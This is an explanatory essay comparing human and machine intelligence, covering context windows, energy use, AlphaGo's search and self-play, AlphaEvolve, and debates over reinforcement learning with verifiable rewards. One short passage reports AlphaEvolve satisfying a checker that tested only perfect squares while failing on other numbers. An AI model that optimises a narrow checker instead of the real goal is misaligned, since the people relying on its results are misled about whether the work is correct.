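desktop computer: 10¹⁰ operations per second ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 10

person: 10¹⁸ operations per second ÷ 10² bits per second = 10¹⁶

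A system with a high ratio never communicates most of what it computes. In the talk *Mind and Machine Intelligence*, Lawrence converted the ratio into the time needed to communicate everything computed in one second. He compared a speaker who says 160 words a minute, at 12 bits a word, with Jean-Dominique Bauby, a magazine editor who wrote a memoir after a stroke by blinking one eye. The speaker conveys about 2,000 bits a minute, while Bauby took two minutes a word and so conveyed 6. These rates imply 15 billion years for the speaker and 5 trillion for Bauby, but the table in the talk gives 5 billion and 15 trillion, so Lawrence seems to have swapped the 5 and the 15. Lawrence (2026) still used the same table in July 2026.

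The human ratio is much less certain than the machine's. Lawrence took 10¹⁸ from an estimate of the computation needed to simulate a brain, and most of those operations would not be thoughts that anyone might want to report. Dividing Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second by 10 bits a second gives a ratio between 10¹² and 10¹⁶. The desktop figure is also out of date for AI. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and can exchange about 1.4 × 10¹³ bits a second with neighbouring chips, so its ratio is around 150. Even with the lowest estimate for the brain, the human ratio is still billions of times larger than the chip's.

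Lawrence thinks people partly make up for their slow communication by modelling one another. In his example, someone comes home to a partner whose mother is seriously ill and silently makes the partner her favourite hot drink. The gesture conveys very few bits, but she understands it because they already know each other so well.

### Why a context window isn't a working memory

A language model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, while a person can hold about four chunks in mind. These figures measure different things, although people often compare the context window with working memory. The text in the window stays unchanged, and for each new token the model compares that token with the earlier ones and combines information from those that match best. The window is therefore more like a book open on a desk, which also gives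 a person hundreds of thousands of words to consult, than like the four digits someone has to remember while multiplying 47 by 86.

The nearest equivalent of working memory in a language model is state tracking, the ability to keep track of something as it changes. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of the game in which someone hides balls under cups and moves the cups around. The model read a long list of swaps across 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and then said where the balls were on one table. Three balls under five cups can be arranged in at most 125 ways, so the positions on all 100 tables take less than 700 bits to store. The task is hard because the model has to update those bits correctly thousands of times.

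With inputs of 512,000 tokens, the strongest models Yen and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were nearly perfect at finding a fact in the text. But on the cup task, and on a similar task with piles of coins, they often did no better than a naive guess. Yen and colleagues note that people can usually do the cup task with pen and paper, though reading that much text at ordinary speed would take about 27 hours. The researchers told the models not to use code, so the test measures what the network can do by itself. A model that could write and run a short program could do the task easily.

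Other tests show that the content of a text can matter as much as its length. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave models about 26,000 random strings of letters and asked them to find five in a row that were in alphabetical order. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 97 per cent of the time. When they scattered eight decoys through the list, each in order except for one swapped pair, the model's success rate fell to 1 per cent. When they grouped the decoys near the answer, it rose to 98 per cent.

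Most failures came from reaching the limit of 16,000 tokens on what the models could write while working. Raising the limit to 128,000 increased GPT-5.4's score on the version without decoys from 62 to 92 per cent. But when Jain and Velingker gave Opus 64,000 tokens on five of the questions where it had run out, it either ran out again or refused to answer.

Old information can also interfere with a model's recall of newer information. *Unable to Forget* (2025) repeatedly changed the value attached to a name and then asked models for the latest one. The more often the value had changed, the more often models gave an earlier one, even though the right answer came just before the question. Psychologists call this proactive interference, and it also affects people, who may give out an old phone number after getting a new one.

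Combining facts from many places is especially hard. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), one version of the open model Qwen3 answered 93 per cent of such questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of documents but only 61 per cent with 200,000. On *CorpusQA* (2026), a test of questions about whole collections of documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80 with 128,000 tokens and 51 with a million. The position of a fact also matters. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that three newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made least use of evidence near the middle, in texts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

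Some of the decline may come from harder questions rather than longer texts. In *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn new material from a document, most models solved 25 to 35 per cent of tasks when the document was under 4,000 tokens and 5 to 10 per cent when it was over 32,000. But the longer documents also contained more to learn. The cup game is better evidence of the effect of length because the swaps don't get harder as the game goes on.

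### Energy and experience

Whether the brain is more energy-efficient than a computer chip depends on how many operations a second the brain's work is equivalent to. Brains are often said to be far more efficient than machines, and the University of Cambridge's *Community Insights* page reports this as Lawrence's view. A B200 chip uses about 1,000 watts, which comes to 2 × 10¹² operations a second per watt. On Carlsmith's figures, a 20-watt brain performs between 5 × 10¹¹ and 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per watt. The brain could therefore be anywhere from a quarter as efficient as the chip to 2,500 times as efficient.

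Energy per task is easier to compare. In *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. A model that drafts a page in reply to such a prompt probably uses less energy than the brain of a person who spends half an hour writing the page, though a model that reasons at length can use much more. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) also estimated that language models on ordinary graphics chips process language at least as efficiently as people. But the estimate included any model that scored as well as GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, so some of that efficiency came from accepting lower-quality output.

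The brain's advantage is much clearer in learning. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model it released in 2024, took 30.84 million hours on chips that each use up to 700 watts, or about 21,600 megawatt-hours. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, so training the model took roughly 6,000 times as much energy. But Meta had to train the model only once and can then copy it, while every person has to learn separately. With more than about 6,000 copies in use, the training energy per copy is less than a brain uses in its first twenty years.

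Llama also needed far more text than any person could read. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. Someone reading eight hours a day would need around 270,000 years to read that much. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt and colleagues, 2023) estimates that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. So Llama received more than 100,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old, who can already hold a conversation.

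Word counts alone don't make a fair comparison, because children also see, touch and ask questions, and evolution has already shaped their brains for learning. The model also learned several languages and many more facts than any child knows. The BabyLM challenge asked researchers to train models on no more than 100 million words, and the best entries did better on its language tests than some models trained on trillions. Better training methods can therefore make up for part of the difference, at least for grammar and simple comprehension. But no model trained on only as many words as a child receives has reached a child's general competence.

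### Twenty more choices

The computer scientist Toby Walsh thought that a much faster machine would not be much more intelligent, because a faster dog still wouldn't play chess. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that nobody has given a dog thousands of years to learn, and that speed does raise scores on timed intelligence tests. Neither could test the claim about the dog, but for some problems it is possible to calculate exactly how little speed helps.

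Suppose someone has a list of n numbers and wants to know whether some of them add up to exactly a given total. Each number can be in or out, so there are 2ⁿ combinations. A machine that checks a billion combinations a second can deal with 46 numbers in a day. One million is about 2²⁰, so for a machine a million times faster:

1,000,000 × 2⁴⁶ ≈ 2²⁰ × 2⁴⁶ = 2⁶⁶

The faster machine can handle 66 numbers in a day, only 20 more than the slower one. With 100 numbers, it would need about 40 million years. Speed helps far more when the work grows slowly as the list gets longer. If a list of n numbers takes n² steps, a machine a million times faster can handle a list a thousand times longer in the same time.

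Building ever faster machines can't overcome this limit, because physics restricts how fast they can be. In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter in a litre of space could do at most about 10⁵¹ operations a second, and only if all its mass became energy. Even if this machine checked one combination with every operation, it could check all the combinations of only 185 numbers in a day. Physical limits therefore matter for a search that doubles with every new choice. Yampolskiy argues that they may be too distant to affect how intelligent machines become, which may be true of many other tasks.

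He also suggests that quantum computers would avoid most limits of this kind. However, when a search over n yes-or-no choices has no structure to exploit, the best quantum method still takes about 2ⁿ⁄² steps. A quantum computer can therefore handle twice as many choices as an ordinary computer in the same number of steps, but every two additional choices still double the work.

Some problems are beyond any program, however long it runs. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program, H, could do this. A programmer could then write a program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If H outputs yes, D runs for ever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, H's output is wrong either way, so H can't exist.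 People have no general method for this problem either, and Yampolskiy points out that a machine could far exceed people without solving it. Many individual cases are easy, and a program may be able to settle hard ones that people can't.

### Better methods

A better method can help more than a million-fold increase in speed. In 1974 Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni published a way to solve the problem of the numbers and the total by splitting the list in half. With 66 numbers, each half has 33, and there are about 8.6 billion ways to choose from each. The program computes and sorts the sums for each half, then looks for one sum from each that together give the total. An ordinary machine doing a billion steps a second can finish in minutes, if it has enough memory to hold the sums. A machine a million times faster that checks every combination would take about 20 hours.

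This method gives an exact answer, but the work still doubles with every two numbers added. For larger problems, programs usually have to do what people do and find a good answer without checking every possibility. Nobody knows whether every problem whose answers are easy to check has a fast exact method. Mathematicians call this question P versus NP, and most expect the answer to be no.

Samuel's checkers program also depended on a good way of scoring positions, since with a bad one, more speed would only have led it to bad moves faster. To exceed people on hard problems, a program usually needs fast hardware and a good method for deciding which possibilities to ignore, which a programmer can write or the program can learn.

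## How can a program do what nobody taught it?

Nobody managed to write a good method for deciding which moves to ignore in the game of Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The board allows about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes that no scientist found a rule of thumb that worked for Go. The best programs played like amateurs until they learned to judge positions for themselves.

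### How a search finds an unlikely move

DeepMind's AlphaGo had two neural networks. The policy network gave each possible move a probability, and the value network estimated who would win from a position. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves in thousands of expert games, then improved it by having AlphaGo play against versions of itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one.

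AlphaGo didn't simply play the move that its policy network rated highest. It used the networks to guide a tree search, which explores possible continuations by simulating one line of play at a time. At each position in a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest total:

Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the move's probability according to the policy network, and c is a constant. The part after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. At the end of each simulation, the program estimates who would win and updates Q for every move in it. After the last simulation, the program plays the move that the most simulations went through.

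Suppose that c is 1 and that the network gives move A a probability of 98 per cent and move B only 2 per cent. Simulations of A give an average result of 0.1, and B starts with a Q of 0 because the program hasn't tried it. After about 100 simulations of A, the totals are:

A: 0.1 + 0.98 × 10 ÷ 101 ≈ 0.197

B: 0 + 0.02 × 10 ÷ 1 = 0.200

The program therefore tries B. If B gives a result of 0.5, its total jumps to about 0.6, and the program uses most of its remaining simulations on B. It ends up playing a move that its own network had given a low probability.

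This probably explains move 37 of the second game, the most famous move of the match. AlphaGo placed a stone further from the edge than players thought sensible, and the stone later helped it win. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in 2015, says in an exhibit on Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would choose that move. With the settings of the example above, the search would first try such an unlikely move after about a million simulations. AlphaGo's real settings were different, but Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that the search must have valued the move very highly to overcome its low probability.

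A network that had learned from strong players' games estimated the figure, so it reflects how unconventional the move was, and a person might still have found it. Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him to his only win, had the same one in ten thousand chance, according to Google DeepMind.

### Learning from its own search

A program that learns by copying people may never get much better than they are. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. DeepMind gave it the rules, and the only board information it received was the current and recent positions of the stones. A single network produced both the move probabilities and the estimate of who would win. The network's parameters started out random, so it played randomly at first.

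Training repeated a simple loop:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations guided by the current network, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. It turns the number of visits to each move into a new set of probabilities. If move B in the example received 1,440 of the 1,600 visits, its new probability would be 90 per cent, although the network had given it 2 per cent.
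3. When the game ends, the rules determine who won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those from the search, and its forecasts come closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

For each position, training tries to reduce the following error:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game (1 or −1), v is the network's forecast, π is a move's probability according to the search, and p is its probability according to the network. The first term is large when the forecast was wrong. The second is large when the network gave a low probability to a move that the search preferred. (The full formula also includes a small penalty for large parameters.)

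The loop works because a search usually finds better moves than the network suggests by itself. The network therefore keeps learning from a slightly stronger version of itself, one with more time to calculate. Samuel's checkers program had also learned from its own search, but it chose from features that Samuel had listed, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network learned its own features from the positions of the stones.

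After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips against its opponent's 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. The larger network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had started by learning from human games and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

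After the network had learned a great deal from the search, AlphaGo Zero still played much better with the search than without it. The final version had a rating of 5,185, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games. When it skipped the search and played the move its network rated highest, its rating was 3,055, slightly below that of the program that had beaten Fan Hui.

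Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first day of training. AlphaGo Zero's advantage therefore didn't come from playing more like a human expert. It found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It was also slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners pick up early.

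DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with a program called AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Some chess programmers objected that the match settings had handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind then ran a 1,000-game match under better conditions, and AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

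AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero was better at choosing which positions to examine, though it didn't necessarily do less work, because judging a position with a neural network takes far more arithmetic. According to *Learning to Play*, AlphaZero was also slightly stronger than AlphaGo Zero at Go, even though it didn't use the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position leaves its value unchanged.

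Chess masters have since learned from AlphaZero's games, but amateurs have beaten strong Go programs by exploiting weaknesses that self-play had not removed. AlphaZero's method also needs exact rules, so that the program can simulate what each move leads to, and a clear result at the end, and few tasks outside games have both.

### Better than every teacher

A program that only imitates people can also become better than any of the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on text records of games from the chess website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. The models learned only to predict the next characters in the record of a game, without being given the rules, a picture of the board or any indication of which moves were good.

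The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, as long as they almost always chose the move they gave the highest probability. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 was therefore nearly 500 points above the best of them, and a player with that lead would normally score more than 90 per cent against them.

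The explanation is that choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote. Suppose three players face the same position many times. Each often finds the best move, but each also has a favourite blunder:

| | Best move | Blunder X | Blunder Y | Blunder Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Ben | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Cal | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Network trained on all three | 50% | 13% | 17% | 20% |

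The network learns the average of the players' move probabilities. If it picks moves in proportion to these averages, it plays the best move half the time, which is worse than Ann. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that a network that chooses this way can never beat the best player it learned from when every player contributes equally in every kind of position.

A setting called temperature changes how the network chooses its moves. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move with its original probability. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100 per cent, which raises the best move from 50 per cent to about 75. Close to zero, it nearly always plays the most probable move, which is the best one, whereas even Ann finds that move only 60 per cent of the time.

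The vote fails when the players make the same mistake. If all three fall for the same trap 60 per cent of the time, the network gives the bad move a probability of 60 per cent and, at low temperature, plays it every time, which makes it worse than any of them. A network can also do better than a player who knows only openings and another who knows only endgames, provided that their mistakes outside their specialities are scattered. It can even do better than a single player it learned from, if that player's errors are random.

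The chess results fit this account fairly well. Choosing the most likely move raised a model's chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. One would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders. The model's move matched Stockfish's first choice 30 per cent of the time at low temperature and 23 per cent at a temperature of 1.

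The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues think this is because the players it learned from were too similar, and they did find that moves in common positions varied less in this set of games than in the other two. However, the two successful models also reached only about 1500, which may be the highest rating such a small network can achieve without seeing the board. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

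*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), by Abreu and colleagues, distinguishes cancelling out errors from two other ways a model can outperform its teachers. A model may learn which teacher to follow on which question, or it may combine what different teachers know to answer a question that none of them could. The researchers tested all three ways with simulated experts who each knew part of an artificial collection of facts, and found that each way depended on particular kinds of variety in the training data.

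A majority vote is a limited explanation of superhuman ability. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues point out that their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. Their models played better than weak players by making fewer of the mistakes those players make, and an ordinary club player could still have beaten them.

### Proposing and checking

A program can go further when it has a checker, a procedure that tests a proposed answer regardless of where it came from. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps a collection of computer programs and asks a language model to suggest changes to them. It runs and scores each new program, then uses the best ones as starting points for further suggestions. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that the language model doesn't learn during this process.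 The improvements accumulate in the collection of programs. The method can work even if most of the suggestions are useless, because the checker discards them.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices, a and b, takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries in the answer. The top right entry, for example, is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, where a₁₂ means the number in row 1 and column 2 of a. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out all seven products. Two of them are:

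a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

When these are added, the a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, leaving the top right entry. This alone saves nothing, since it still takes two multiplications. But Strassen's method uses each of these products again in another entry, so seven multiplications are enough for all four entries.

Two 4-by-4 matrices can be multiplied by treating each as a 2-by-2 grid of 2-by-2 matrices. Strassen's method, applied to the grids and again to each product of the smaller matrices, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the ordinary 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48, using complex numbers, which include the square root of −1.

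This problem suits AlphaEvolve because an answer is much easier to check than to find. Each of the 48 products is a combination of one matrix's 16 entries times a combination of the other's 16, and the result is added to some of the answer's 16 entries. Each product therefore needs 48 coefficients, and a complete method is a list of 48 × 48 = 2,304. A computer can quickly multiply everything out and confirm that the unwanted terms cancel, but nobody could find the right coefficients by trying all the possibilities. The language model found the list indirectly, by improving a program that searched for it. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this approach "meta-search".

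Saving one multiplication in 49 matters more for large matrices, because a program can apply the method again and again to smaller and smaller blocks. With matrices 4,096 numbers across, it does so six times:

(48 ÷ 49)⁶ ≈ 0.88

The new method therefore needs about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. In general, the number of multiplications grows as n^2.792, where n is the width of the matrix, rather than Strassen's n^2.807. That doesn't make the new method 12 per cent faster in practice, because it also needs additions. Mathematicians already knew methods whose number of operations grows more slowly still, at around n^2.37, but these are only faster for matrices too large for any real computer.

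*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* describes AlphaEvolve's method as the first with 48 multiplications, but Dumas and colleagues mention an earlier announcement of a similar result. A method that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 also multiplies 4-by-4 matrices of ordinary numbers with 48 multiplications, but it relies on a × b being equal to b × a. This isn't true when a and b are themselves matrices, so the method can't be repeated on blocks. In 2022 an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaTensor, found a method with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

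People soon improved on AlphaEvolve's answer. Dumas and colleagues used a symmetry of matrix multiplication to turn it into another method with 48 multiplications that needs only fractions instead of complex numbers. Their version works in almost every number system, except mainly those where 1 + 1 = 0. They also reduced the number of additions. The program had found a method among a huge number of possibilities that people had searched for decades, and mathematicians who understood how those possibilities were structured then found a better, related one.

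DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and reported that it matched the best known answer for about three-quarters of them and improved on it for about a fifth. AlphaEvolve can find a good answer without finding the reason it works. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked for a construction that would work for every whole number n, but scored it only when n was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found the best possible answer for the squares, sometimes by producing the right construction directly and sometimes by happening on something that worked without the principle behind it. AlphaEvolve improves whatever the checker measures, so if the checker tests only the squares, a program can score well and still fail on other numbers.

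### Training on answers that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a checker to change the language model itself. A computer can check, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether software passes its tests or whether a proof is valid, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Nobody has to judge the model's work or show it how to solve a problem.

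In a common version, the model writes several attempts at the same problem and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in attempts with a negative one.

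DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this kind of training for DeepSeek-R1, a model it released in January 2025. R1 learned to write long solutions in which it checks and corrects its own steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that such behaviour came from training and that nobody programmed it in, so it counts as an emergent capability. But the model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text, including examples of people checking their work, so it might have had the behaviour before the training with rewards began.

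Under this formula, the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail, because every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model would have to learn from these very problems to extend what it can do.

### New ability, or old ability made reliable?

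Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this training lets a model solve problems that it couldn't solve before. They compared trained models with the base models they came from, using a measure called pass@k. It is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each try, the chance of at least one success is:

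1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The best model for one try may not be the best for many. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Problem A, each try | Problem B, each try | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | over 99% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks four times as good with one try, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

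Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models, and in programming and visual problems as well as mathematics. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. With 128 tries at each problem in Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version. As training went on, the share of its training problems that one model solved in a single try rose from 26 to 43 per cent, while the share it solved within 256 tries fell.

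A model with 256 tries might guess the right number, so the researchers read some of the solutions. They looked at the hardest primary school problems that a base model had solved, those it got right less than 5 per cent of the time, and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. They also found that the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably and doesn't add new ones. Learning from a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, raised the results at every number of tries.

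Nvidia researchers disagreed, arguing in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and used too narrow a range of problems. They trained a small model for much longer on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, while limiting how far it could drift from its earlier behaviour. They reported that it solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many tries it had. It improved most on the problems where the base model had been weakest. Yue and colleagues had tested more attempts per problem, but had left open whether a model given much more training would eventually beat the base model.

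Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how a new ability could arise from old ones. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each right 30 per cent of the time. If training raises this to 70 per cent, the chance of getting all five right changes from

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2% to 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

Wang and colleagues trained models on single steps in four artificial kinds of algebra, then tested them on new problems that took two to five steps. After training, the models could solve some problems that they had failed in 128 tries before. Success rates on whole problems correlated with success rates on their individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made the models worse at some skills.

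Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many tries the base model gets. A model with a 0.2 per cent chance of solving a problem will probably fail 128 times in a row, but it has about an 86 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. Yue and colleagues would say that it could already solve the problem, while Wang and colleagues would say that it couldn't. For longer problems, the difference is more than a matter of definition. If a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a billion tries. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it will succeed in 74 per cent of tries. Nobody could use a model that succeeds once in a billion tries, so it makes little sense to say that training only made it more reliable.

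*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines what training changes in a model. Training raised a small model's success rate from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students. If training only makes likely solutions likelier, choosing the base model's most probable solutions more often should produce the same gain. This brought no consistent improvement on the AIME, though it helped a little on easier problems.

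They then let the base model write the solutions, but replaced its next token with the trained model's whenever the two models disagreed about the most likely one. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions and raised the success rate to 18.4 per cent. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised its success rate to 13.2 per cent. So nearly all the gain came from a small number of choices, and the base model could write the rest of the solution once those were made for it.

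The mixture also solved more problems in 256 tries than the trained model, 67.5 per cent against 61.4. This suggests that training had needlessly removed some useful variety. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces this loss to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Training narrows the model to one way of answering them, and if that way is wrong, the rare correct solutions disappear.

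Cai and colleagues avoided the loss by adding a little outside help. They gave each model 256 tries at every problem, picked 20 that it barely solved or narrowly failed to solve, and showed it worked solutions from a teacher. They then continued with reinforcement learning and repeated the whole process three times. On average, pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by half a point. This shows that training can extend what a model can do, but not that rewards alone are enough, because some of the new methods came from the teacher.

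The most sceptical recent result is weaker than it sounds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised its pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes that training "does not expand" what a model can do. Those pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30. If the test had only 30 problems, the decline came from one problem.

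The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the effect of training depends on how hard the problems are for the base model. If the model already solves them fairly often, training mostly makes it more reliable. New behaviour is more likely to appear when the problems are slightly too hard for it. This fits most of the evidence, including the disagreement between Yue and colleagues and the Nvidia researchers. But these experiments mostly used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and AI companies train far larger ones for far longer.

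Progress through self-play was much clearer for AlphaGo Zero, partly because its opponent was always as strong as it was, so even its games as a beginner had a winner to learn from. Its search also kept finding better moves than its network could suggest. A language model that practises on a fixed set of problems usually has neither advantage. It can learn from a hard problem only after it happens to solve it, so it needs difficult problems that it can sometimes solve, and harder ones as it improves.

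## Do new abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

A language model first learns only to predict text, and many of the abilities that training with rewards later makes more reliable come from this stage. In the early 2020s, researchers noticed that some of these abilities seemed to be missing from every model up to a certain size and present in the next one. Some of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Others are real, but the size at which they happen depends partly on chance and on how long the model trains.

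### From ammonia to language models

The idea that adding more of the same can produce something new is older than language models. The physicist Philip Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that all matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could work out everything else from them. He argued that entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. A similar molecule twice as heavy does this a tenth as often, and a sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does. Larger molecules therefore have a permanent shape, which the smallest ones lack. Anderson also noted that physicists knew every fundamental law behind superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, for 30 years before they explained it.

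In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988), the computer scientist Daniel Hillis asked whether intelligence could arise from neurons as snowflakes arise from water molecules. He saw that the idea appealed to engineers because it would let them build a thinking machine without first understanding thought. But he warned that the concept of emergence doesn't explain how to build such a machine or why it would work. Companies now build language models that they only partly understand, but they have to train the models as well as make them large.

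Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the word a narrower meaning. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. In a typical test, a model read a few solved examples and then a new question. Scores stayed close to guessing as models grew, then rose well above it. Here are some of the sizes at which they reported that abilities appeared:

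| Ability | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Doing better on word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Word in Context, a test of what a word means in different sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

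GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context even at its largest size, and its makers suspected that its design or training task was to blame. Google's PaLM later succeeded without the changes they had suggested, but only in its 540-billion-parameter version. Wei and colleagues didn't claim that the model sizes at which these abilities appeared were fixed, and they expected better training data to lower them.

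### The ten-token answer

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a simpler explanation for many of the jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and it counts as right only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

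| Accuracy per token | Whole answers right | Average wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Judged by the second column, the weakest of these models can't do the task at all and the strongest nearly always can. The third column shows steady improvement from the weakest model to the strongest on the same answers.

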